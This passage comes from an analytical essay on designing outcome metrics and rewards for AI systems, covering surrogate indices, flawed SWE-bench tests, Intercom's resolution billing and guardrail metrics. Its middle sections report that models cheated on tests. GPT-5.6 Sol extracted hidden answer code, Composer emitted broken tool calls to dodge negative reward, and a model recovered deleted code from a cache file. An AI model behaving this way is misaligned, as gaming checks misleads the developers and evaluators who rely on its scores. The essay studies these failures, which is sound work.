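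Cost was an understandable choice, because one purpose of the programme was to save money and insurers record costs thoroughly. The mistake was also not hard to correct once someone had found it. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with Obermeyer's team on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

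This is encouraging for outcome metrics, since outcome data helped people find a bad metric and build a better one. But the researchers first had to suspect that cost might be a poor measure of illness, and they needed records of illness to check. Even the improved target involves judgment. A plain count of chronic conditions, for example, gives high blood pressure the same weight as kidney failure.

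### Short and long horizons

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the forecasts against what happened within a year. Companies often want to know about effects that take longer to appear, but they can't wait years to judge every change. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), in *Metrics for Experimentation and the Overall Evaluation Criterion*, say that metrics for experiments must be measurable while the experiment runs and sensitive enough to be useful. They also say that people should believe the overall evaluation criterion has a causal effect on long-term objectives. This last requirement is the hardest to check because a short experiment ends before the long-term effects appear.

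Google's search ads show how much the time horizon can matter. If Google shows more ads, it may earn more immediately. But people who keep seeing poor ads can learn to ignore ads in general, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. Hohnhold and colleagues found this learning hard to measure because it was small compared with the immediate effect of changing the ads, which also varied with the seasons and with other updates.

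For several months, the researchers showed one group the new arrangement of ads and another group the old one. Then they showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. Because they could measure this only at the end, the researchers added a second experiment, in which they showed the new arrangement to a fresh random set of users each day. This let them make daily comparisons between new users of the arrangement and people who had seen it for weeks.

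People's willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level, along a roughly exponential curve. In *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), Hohnhold and colleagues traced the change to the quality of the ads that people had seen or clicked. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers report that this was good for both users and the business, and concede that short tests might have favoured more ads.

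This is Google's own account, but it has some outside support. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* used three natural experiments on Yahoo's front page, covering about 10 million people. Those who saw intrusive ads visited, searched and clicked up to 6% less, and the reduction continued over sixty days.

Hohnhold and colleagues couldn't run a months-long study for every change, so they built a model that predicts the long-term effect from measures of ad quality, and based a new overall evaluation criterion (OEC) on it. They had very few data points to fit the model to, because each one required its own long study. The model could predict the effects of many changes to Google's ads system, but they left out changes to page design, which they found much harder to model.

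### The surrogate index

Economists have a general method for this problem. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures, which they call surrogates, into a prediction of the long-term outcome. They begin with older records that contain both, and estimate

$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x]$$

where *Y* is the long-term outcome, *S* the surrogates and *X* a person's characteristics beforehand. This function is the surrogate index. Next they take an experiment that has measured only the surrogates, calculate the index for each participant, and compare the averages. With random assignment, the estimated long-term effect is

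$$E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{treated}] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid \text{control}]$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that smaller classes raise pupils' maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 1. In older records, each extra point in maths is associated with $300 more in annual adult earnings, and each extra point in reading with $200. The estimated effect of smaller classes on annual adult earnings is then 2 × $300 + 1 × $200, or $800.

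The method takes its weights from the records, so nobody has to judge whether maths matters more than reading. Someone still has to choose earnings as the outcome to predict and decide which short-term measures to collect, and the answer is correct only under certain assumptions.

The key one is surrogacy, which requires that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. In symbols, with *W* for whether someone received the treatment,

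$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

One assumption is that once the surrogates and a person's earlier characteristics are known, knowing whether they received the treatment adds no information about the long-term outcome. This would be false if smaller classes also taught children self-control, and self-control raised their earnings without affecting their test scores. A second assumption, comparability, is that the surrogates predict the outcome in the experiment just as they did in the older records.

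Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California that had nine years of results from four places. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and used the other three places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted later ones. Six quarters of data produced estimates close to Riverside's actual long-run effects. For employment, the standard errors were also 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the full nine years. The result is impressive, but all four places ran the same kind of programme.

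Athey and colleagues could check the assumptions only because they had set some results aside, since the older records and the short experiment provide no way to test them. They propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in several studies, so that researchers could use six quarters of data to judge the next job-training programme. How far researchers can trust such a library depends on how closely the next programme resembles the previous ones.

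Their advertising example shows how the index can mispredict when it doesn't. Suppose the older records cover informative ads, and 1 in 20 people who click buys the product. An informative ad that gets 100 clicks should then lead to about 5 purchases. If a clickbait ad gets 200 clicks from people who have no interest in the product, the index predicts 10 purchases, but perhaps one person buys. (These figures are invented.) Adding time spent on the website as a second surrogate would probably reduce the error, because most of these visitors would leave at once.

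More generally, when the index is linear, the long-term effect of an action *a* has two parts:

$$\Delta Y(a) = \beta\,\Delta S(a) + \delta(a)$$

The first is the effect that the index predicts from the change in the surrogates. The second, δ, is the index's error, which arises either because the action also affects the outcome other than through the surrogates or because the surrogates no longer predict the outcome as they used to. For informative ads δ is close to zero, and for clickbait it is large and negative. It can also be positive, as when an ad impresses people who don't click but buy the product a month later.

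People who design experiments by hand mostly try variations on what others have tried, so they have some reason to expect δ to stay small. A system trained on the index can try a great many actions beyond such variations, and training favours those with the highest predicted effect, however they achieve it. If clickbait gets more clicks than any honest ad, the system will learn to write clickbait. The index may underrate the actions the system tries as often as it overrates them, but the system will tend to settle on overrated ones.

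This weakens the argument that outcome metrics can lead a system beyond what human raters would approve. Silver and Sutton expect such a system to discover strategies that people would never have thought of. Older records are least informative about those strategies, because nobody has tried them and waited for the long-term result. Using the long-term outcome itself as the metric removes this problem, but the system may then have to wait years for each reward.

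AdLlama avoided much of this risk by learning only from ads that people had written. If a later version tested its own wordings, Meta would need to check whether clicks still lead to purchases, because the new ads could attract clicks in ways the old ones didn't.

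## Defining what counts as success

Someone has to define what counts as a finished task, even though this metric seems to avoid the problems with adult earnings, which take decades to measure, and clicks, which may never lead to a purchase. When someone asks an agent to fix a bug, the outcome comes soon afterwards, but software can log the bug as fixed only if someone has written a rule for recognising a fix.

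The rule has four parts. A passing condition states what has to be true of a finished task, and a checker, which may be a person or a program, decides whether it is true. Some cases will be ambiguous, so the designers need a policy for scoring them. They also have to decide which cases to leave out altogether, such as runs that crashed. Together these decisions produce a success rate:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\sum_i c_i s_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

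Here *s*ᵢ is the score for case *i*, between 0 and 1, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the case counts and 0 if the designers leave it out. Suppose an agent clearly completes 60 of 100 tasks, clearly fails 20, and finishes the other 20 by a dubious method. The same work gives a success rate of 60% if the dubious cases count as failures, 75% if the designers leave them out, and 80% if they count as successes.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

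SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and for about two years it was a standard measure of how well AI systems program. A model is given a description of the problem and the project's code, and proposes a change. Software runs tests on the change that are hidden from the model. Some of these tests failed before the original human fix and passed after it, and the rest check that nothing else has broken. If the change passes them all, the problem counts as solved.

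In the projects themselves, a proposed change (a pull request, or PR) passes if the maintainers, the people who look after the code, read it and decide to merge it. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared this condition with passing the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written, almost all of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. Nobody told the maintainers which changes came from AI.

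The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR took this as the most a model could reasonably achieve and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so that 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the models' test scores, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

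Many of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't properly fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed a real failure.

METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after a maintainer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made the agents' changes easier to accept.

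The maintainers' verdict is also imperfect, since they rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted. They mostly disagreed about finishing touches, and on average they rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being ready. But a designer who uses "a maintainer would merge it" as the passing condition is relying on human raters again, with their cost and inconsistency. Tests are cheaper and more consistent, but they cover less of what a maintainer cares about.

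Some developers combine the two approaches. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains a programming agent called Composer. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correct code, along with extra rewards for coding style and communication. The team added some of these extra rewards during training, after it saw behaviour it disliked that rewarding correctness had not prevented. At one point, for example, the model started leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments.

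### A customer who leaves

Customer service has no test suite, so success has to be defined by what customers do. Intercom, a software company, sells a support agent called Fin and charges businesses $0.99 for each query it resolves, so it has had to publish its definition of a resolution. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom counts a resolution as confirmed if the customer replies with something like "that helped". It assumes a resolution if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

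Like Bing's searchers, customers who stop asking may have found what they need or given up. Sher acknowledges that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge, even in a later billing period. The definition includes no such cancellation for a customer who phones the company instead.

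When a human employee takes over, the result depends on why Fin handed the conversation over. If the business wrote a procedure that told Fin to do so at that point, Intercom counts a successful outcome and charges $0.99. If Fin hands over by default because the customer asked for a person, there is no charge. But the business can also have Fin collect information before the handover. If the customer goes quiet at that stage, the conversation counts as resolved, even though the customer had asked for a person. (Sher also writes that Intercom doesn't charge if a customer explicitly asks for a human agent at any point, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

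The definition is reasonable enough as a basis for pricing. Both sides can read it, and a business that dislikes it can change its settings or buy something else. The risk is greater if a developer trains a model on it. VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6* reports that Intercom trained Apex, the model that now writes most of Fin's answers, using reinforcement learning based on real resolution outcomes. The article also describes the training as teaching the model to tell a resolved issue from a frustrated customer, but doesn't explain how Intercom labelled the two. If Intercom used the billing definition, an answer that made a customer give up quietly would have earned the same reward as one that solved the problem.

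The definition also makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Intercom reports that Apex resolves 73.1% of queries, and that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each resolve 71.1%. If one in twenty of Apex's resolutions came from customers who had given up, they would make up about 3.7 percentage points of its rate, more than its 2-point lead. Apex would still be ahead if customers gave up equally often with every model, but the resolution rate can't show whether they do.

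Intercom's chief executive writes in *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) that one large gaming company's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% after it switched to Apex. A jump of that size probably reflects a real change in the answers, which may have solved more problems or just led more customers to stop replying.

### Errors in the checker

Even confirmed resolutions need checking, because customers write things like "yeah thx" or "Yes, but apparently my email is also wrong". Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains that the company had been using a large language model to classify these replies, and trained a much smaller model on 900,000 exchanges that the large one had labelled. On new exchanges, the two models agreed about 96.5% of the time on whether the feedback was positive, negative or absent. The small model recognised 91% of the replies that the large one had marked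 as negative.

These figures measure agreement between two models, and Intercom accepts that the larger one also makes mistakes. Either kind of mistake costs somebody money. If the checker mistakes a complaint for thanks, Fin stops helping the customer and Intercom bills the business for a failure. If it mistakes thanks for a complaint, Fin keeps working on a problem it has already solved.

Program tests can give the wrong result every time, even though they seem more trustworthy because anyone can rerun them and get the same result. OpenAI found many such tests in two audits it published in 2026, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The second audit covered the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way.

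| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least 6 | 5 |
| Tasks with serious flaws | 59.4% of the 138 | 249 according to the engineers, 200 according to AI agents and a researcher |
| Share of the whole set | At least 16% | About 30%, by OpenAI's own estimate |

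The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so most of its remaining failures may have had little to do with programming ability.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to add support for Python's type hints to a tool that draws class diagrams. The original programmer had put part of the solution in a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests required a function with that name. That name wasn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

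In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the description did. One description covered a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The people who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular change, which they had usually discussed at length with other contributors. The benchmark's designers then used the same tests to judge any solution. OpenAI had tried to remove such problems in 2024, when it created SWE-bench Verified by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidates.

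METR's maintainers found fewer unfair rejections. In a small sample of changes that had failed the tests, they would have accepted a change on only 1 of 27 problems. But METR asked whether particular failed changes deserved to pass, whereas OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct change. The answers can differ because a weak model's change may be wrong even when the test it faces is also faulty.

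Narrow tests can even favour models that were trained on the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, which involved the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model using only the description would probably have failed.

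When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that recommendation after the second audit. The estimate of about 30% lies between the two counts in the table (34.1% and 27.4% of the tasks). Both counts cover only tasks that the automated filter had already flagged, so the true share could be higher.

The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. In training, such tests are probably worse than overly strict ones. An overly strict test mainly withholds reward from some good work, while a test that checks too little rewards unfinished work, so training produces more of it.

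### Scoring work that broke the rules

A careful checker may find that a system completed a task by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended largely on how METR treated such cases. METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time.

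METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted partial work containing code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

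| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement of the model's abilities.

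It makes sense to count a run as a failure if the model used a shortcut to get past the checker, because it didn't do the task as set. But the model may have been able to do the work properly, so this rule could underestimate its ability. Counting such runs as successes measures what the model can get past the checker by any means, which might be useful to a security team but is a poor measure of how well the model programs.

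Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for estimating the time horizon. Discarding them would have been close to neutral if the model had cheated at random. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

METR still had to assess the model's abilities, so it used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

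In training, METR's usual rule helps a developer avoid rewarding cheating only when somebody detects it. A run with undetected cheating still earns full marks, so the rule penalises clumsy cheating more reliably than skilful cheating. METR has a related worry that if future models misbehave less often in tests, they may just have become better at evading the monitoring.

### Cases that don't count

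Leaving a case out of training can teach a system something too. Cursor's earlier work on Tab, the part of its editor that suggests a programmer's next edit, shows why. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

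$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training favours showing a suggestion above that point and staying silent below it. Cursor chose this threshold, which implies that one useful suggestion makes up for three unwanted ones. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, seems to have used a threshold of 15% in 2022, at which one useful suggestion makes up for nearly six unwanted ones. The right threshold depends on how much an interruption bothers a programmer, which a log of accepted suggestions can't measure.

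The trained version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Users benefited mainly from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

The designers of Tab deliberately gave silence a reward of zero. When they trained Composer, they created similar zeros by accident. Cursor described the training method in March 2026 in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. The company releases a version of the model, records how users respond to it and turns those responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks the new version against a set of standard tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours.

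Composer issues tool calls, which are structured commands to do things like read a file or run a program. Some calls are invalid and do nothing, and the team originally discarded training examples that contained them. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

For example, suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1, and a discarded attempt leaves the model unchanged, as a reward of 0 would. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, a genuine attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes genuine attempts rarer and broken calls more common. On a task that it solves 80% of the time, a genuine attempt earns +0.6 on average, so the model keeps trying. Excluding broken calls therefore harms training on hard tasks, where a developer most needs the model to improve. Cursor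 solved the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

Developers face a similar choice about runs that exceed the maximum length, which some researchers leave out of training. According to the Cursor Research Team, one group found that leaving them out made outputs grow too quickly, perhaps because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the limit. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding these runs in small trials and kept them in.

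A less obvious problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, so they couldn't simply penalise questions. Because the reward never made another question worse than an edit that might fail, the rate of editing fell steeply until the team changed the reward.

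Intercom's billing rule creates the opposite incentive. When a customer doesn't reply, Intercom records a resolution if Fin offered an answer, but not if it asked a clarifying question. A model trained on this rule would learn to guess when it should ask for clarification.

Cursor measured the results of its training in an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or any margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller changes are.

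### Faults that users don't notice

Jackson and colleagues admit that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, but they think cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the simulation shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done and react when the model fails to help, so each attempt at reward hacking "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

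The point about definition is correct, but it depends on an assumption that a metric designer has to establish. The claim about bug reports is more useful, and it is convincing for some faults. For example, a programmer who asks for an edit and gets a fourth question in reply will probably complain, and the complaint can lower the reward.

Yet Cursor's examples don't show users exposing the faults. Jackson and colleagues write that they caught the fall in editing "through monitoring", but don't say how they found the broken tool calls. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes further reward hacking in artificial tasks, where the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and tests checked the result. In one, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. Cursor found this with AI monitoring tools. The example shows how much Cursor relies on looking for faults itself,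 though it doesn't refute the claim about users, because no users took part in those tasks.

Users can only react to what they notice, and Cursor usually gets their feedback within an hour of an edit. If an edit adds a function that works today but that nobody will understand in six months, users won't complain in that hour. The edit stays in the code, and Cursor counts that as a good sign even if the user never read it.

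*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) gives some evidence that such faults build up. It followed open-source projects that adopted Cursor and analysed about 195,000 warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for poor style and needless complexity. After adoption, 16 of the 20 types of warning became more common. New warnings about complexity rose from about 7.6 to 22.9 per project per month.

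The projects were also producing code faster, which would raise the number of warnings even if its quality stayed the same. A warning is not necessarily a bug, and some developers may have noticed the untidy code and not minded. The study also covers Cursor as a whole and came out before the company described its live training of Composer, so it can't show that the reward caused the increase. But it does suggest that these faults can accumulate while people keep using the product. They resemble the faults that maintainers found when METR paid them to examine code that had passed its tests.

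Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete piece of work instead of a single edit. But users will also have more code to read and will have seen less of how the agent wrote it. They will be in much the same position as the students in Wen's experiment, who had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

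## Guardrail metrics and the weights between goals

Programmers may not notice that an AI tool is filling their project with tangled code, but code-checking software can count the warnings. Once designers know about a side effect like this, they can make the count a guardrail metric and reject any change that pushes it past a set limit. A guardrail protects only against harms that somebody thought to track, and designers still have to decide how much harm to accept in return for a gain.

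### How a guardrail works

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) explains how Spotify decides whether to release a change to its streaming service. In the paper's example, a team wants to increase the minutes of music people play. The increase might come from people listening to fewer podcasts, so podcast minutes are the guardrail. The change passes if music minutes rise and podcast minutes don't fall by more than a chosen margin.

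The team has to make three judgments. It has to decide what needs protecting, which includes podcasts and might include the sleep of people who listen until two in the morning. It has to choose the margin. It also needs a policy for a change that greatly increases music listening but reduces podcast listening by slightly more than the margin allows.

Large companies reuse their lists of harms from one test to the next. Microsoft's experimentation team recommends that all of a product's experiments compute the same core set of metrics, including guardrails, whichever feature they test. Airbnb built its guardrails because each of its teams pursues its own goals. According to InfoQ (2021), the system aims to stop a team from launching a change that improves its own metrics but damages another team's. This is a sensible way to find harms that matter to some part of the company, but it is more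 likely to miss harms that fall on outsiders or that no team is responsible for.

A change that crosses a limit can go to human review instead of being rejected automatically. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and test changes to recommendation systems. The system blocks changes that do severe damage and refers moderate cases to people, because automatic vetoes would also stop many useful changes. But a training run makes too many updates for people to review one by one, so its designers have to build the guardrail into the reward or check finished versions of the model before release.

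### Weights and limits

Designers can combine a main metric *R* with guarded goods *G*₁, *G*₂ and so on in two ways. They can give each good a weight and maximise the sum:

$$\max \; R + \sum_i w_i G_i$$

Or they can set a limit for each good and maximise *R* alone within those limits:

$$\max \; R \quad \text{subject to} \quad G_i \ge c_i \text{ for every } i$$

AdLlama's length penalty was a weight. Bing's overall evaluation criterion also weighs revenue against measures of users' experience. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on experiments, recommends using a single weighted metric like this where possible.

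LinkedIn used a guardrail when it changed how much free service a job advertisement gets before the employer has to pay for promotion. Giving less away may bring in more paying employers, but job seekers may find fewer jobs they want. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (Wu and Yan, 2026) describes a policy that varies the free allowance by type of job. The policy maximises a target metric based on paid conversions, provided that job seekers' engagement falls by no more than δ. Estimating the two effects separately cut the risk to engagement by over 10% for the same gain in the target.

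Wu and Yan prefer a limit because it avoids "contested weights" and suits companies where different teams own different metrics. This is a practical advantage, since two managers who would argue for weeks about how many job applications are worth a dollar may quickly agree that engagement shouldn't fall by more than 1%. But their limit still implies an exchange rate, even if they never discuss one. Economists call it a shadow price, which *YUKTI* (2026) defines as how much the best achievable result changes for each unit by which a limit is relaxed.

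A small example shows how to find this price. Suppose people value three things, *a*, *b* and *c*, and their true value is

$$\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{c}, \qquad a+b+c=12$$

The square roots mean that each extra unit of something is worth less than the one before. Equal shares of 4 give the highest possible true value, 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Suppose a designer measures only *a* and *b* and trains a system to maximise √*a* + √*b*. The system moves everything out of *c*, which raises the proxy from 4 to 4.90 but lowers the true value from 6 to 4.90. A guardrail on *c* recovers some or all of the loss, depending on the limit.

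| Limit on *c* | *a* and *b* (each) | Proxy | True value | Implied price of *c* | What another unit of *c* is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4.90 | 4.90 | – | – |
| At least 1 | 5.5 | 4.69 | 5.69 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| At least 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| At least 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With a limit of *c*, the best possible proxy score is √(2(12 − *c*)). Raising the limit slightly therefore lowers the score by

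$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(12-c)}}$$

for each unit of *c*, and this is the implied price. At a limit of 1, it is about 0.21. A designer who had instead told the system to maximise √*a* + √*b* + 0.213*c* would have got almost exactly the same result. So the limit of 1 treats another unit of *c* as worth 0.21, when people actually value it at 0.50.

The best limit is 4, where the value the limit implies for *c* matches its real value. To know that it is 4 and not 1 or 8, the designer has to know how much *c* is worth compared with *a* and *b*, which is also what the designer would need to know to choose a weight. The managers who agreed on 1% therefore settled on a number without discussing how much each goal is worth.

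Weights and limits behave differently when circumstances change. A limit of 4 on *c* and a weight of 0.25 on *c* were both perfect for the old budget. If the budget doubles to 24, a system with the limit puts all the extra resources into *a* and *b*, for a true value of 8.32, while a system with the weight puts them all into *c*, for a true value of 8.00. Equal shares would give 8.49, so both settings need revising.

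Some guardrails contain a weight as well as a limit. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) measures what advertisers get from a market as the number of clicks plus ten times the number of conversions (purchases, for example). A new pricing rule passes only if it keeps at least 97% of this total. An advertiser with 1,000 clicks and 20 conversions has a total of 1,200, so it could lose up to 36 clicks or 3 conversions and the rule would still pass. Choosing these two numbers meant judging how many clicks a conversion is worth and how much of the total advertisers could lose.

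### False alarms and missed harm

So far, the example has assumed that designers can measure *c* exactly. In an A/B test, they see only an estimate, and a guardrail metric may appear to fall by luck. Suppose a team checks 20 independent guardrails and raises an alarm whenever a metric has fallen by an amount that chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. If the change is completely harmless, the probability of at least one false alarm is

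$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Bing had more than 250 experiments running on a typical day in 2013. If all of them had been harmless and each had used 20 such guardrails, about 160 would have raised at least one false alarm. The number would be lower in practice because real metrics tend to rise and fall together, but a team that gets alarms every day will still learn to ignore them.

Requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, but the team would miss more real harm. Small tests already miss a lot of it. Suppose a change truly lowers a guarded metric by 1%, and the estimate of that change has a standard error of 1 percentage point. A test for harm at the 5% level will detect the fall only about 26% of the time, and a careless team may treat the other 74% of results as evidence of safety.

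Spotify reverses the burden of proof by using non-inferiority tests for its guardrails. A change passes only if the data rule out a fall as large as the margin. This makes a considerable difference, even with the same data and a margin of 1%.

| True effect on the guarded metric | Chance of passing a test for harm | Chance of passing a non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 26% |
| 1% fall | 74% | 5% |

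Choosing between a test for harm and a non-inferiority test requires someone to decide whose losses matter more, even though statisticians can describe the choice precisely. When the evidence is weak, a test for harm leaves most of the risk with users, while a non-inferiority test shifts it to the company, which has to abandon many harmless improvements or run larger tests.

Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding non-inferiority guardrails makes Spotify more likely to reject a harmless change, but not more likely to release a harmful one, since a change has to pass every guardrail. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent guardrails, its chance of passing them all is about 1%. Raising that to 80% requires a pass rate of about 99% on each guardrail, which takes roughly two and a half times as many users. Halving the margin of harm that a guardrail tolerates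 takes four times as many users. A team with too few users may therefore choose a margin because its test can detect it, rather than because the harm would be acceptable.

These calculations also assume that the people in one group don't affect those in the other. For example, a discount in one part of a city may draw drivers away from another, so the comparison area looks worse than it would have without the experiment. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) tested statistical estimates under this kind of interference. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so less often, until the method explicitly allowed for the bias.

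### When goals conflict

Sometimes a guardrail leads a team to improve its idea. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (Kohavi, 2013) describes a test of advertisements with extra links to specific parts of the advertiser's site. The team wanted to increase revenue per user without worsening key measures of user engagement. The links raised revenue but worsened those measures, probably because the ads took up more of the page.

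Bing then showed fewer ads per search to make up for the space. Revenue was still higher by tens of millions of dollars a year, and the effect on users was neutral. Dmitriev (2016) presents the test as a constrained problem, in which a revenue gain counts as long as the ads take up the same vertical space on average.

The team would have released the first version if it had looked only at revenue, and might have done so if it had used a weighted sum with a high weight on revenue. The limit gave it a reason to look for a version with no loss to users, and it found one. By these measures, Bing's users ended up neither better nor worse off, while Bing made much more money. The designers could have kept some of that revenue and given up the rest to show even fewer ads. They chose "no worse" as the limit instead, which gave all the measured gain to the company.

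Facebook faced a conflict that was harder to avoid through design. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that the company asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to rate widely seen posts "bad for the world". A team trained an algorithm to predict these ratings and moved the posts it flagged lower in people's feeds.

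In early tests, people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved this version.

A Facebook spokesman replied that the company never changes the news feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that the article's sources had no power to make these decisions. But according to the summary, Facebook tried a different approach because sessions fell. Sessions had become the guardrail, and Facebook would accept almost no drop in them. This implies that people saw additional bad posts so that Facebook would lose no visits. Roose and colleagues don't give the figures needed to work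 out how many.

Bing's designers chose sessions per user as a sign of satisfied users. The metric may mean something different on a social network, where people may come back because a post made them angry. Facebook could have learned more by asking the people who visited less whether they missed it. Facebook's designers also couldn't tell from the outcome data whether a post was bad for the world, so they went back to asking people for their opinions.

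After the November presidential election that year, Mark Zuckerberg agreed that Facebook's algorithm should give more weight to the company's secret scores for the quality of news publishers. CNN and *The New York Times* became more visible, and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the new weight, but executives said it had always been temporary. Zuckerberg could decide how much news quality counted in an algorithm that ranked posts for more than two billion people.

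### Qualities left off the list

In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the system took everything from *c* because its objective left *c* out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves how general this problem is. In the paper's model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only *J* of them, with *J* < *L*. More of any attribute makes the person better off, but resources are limited, so at some point the system can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

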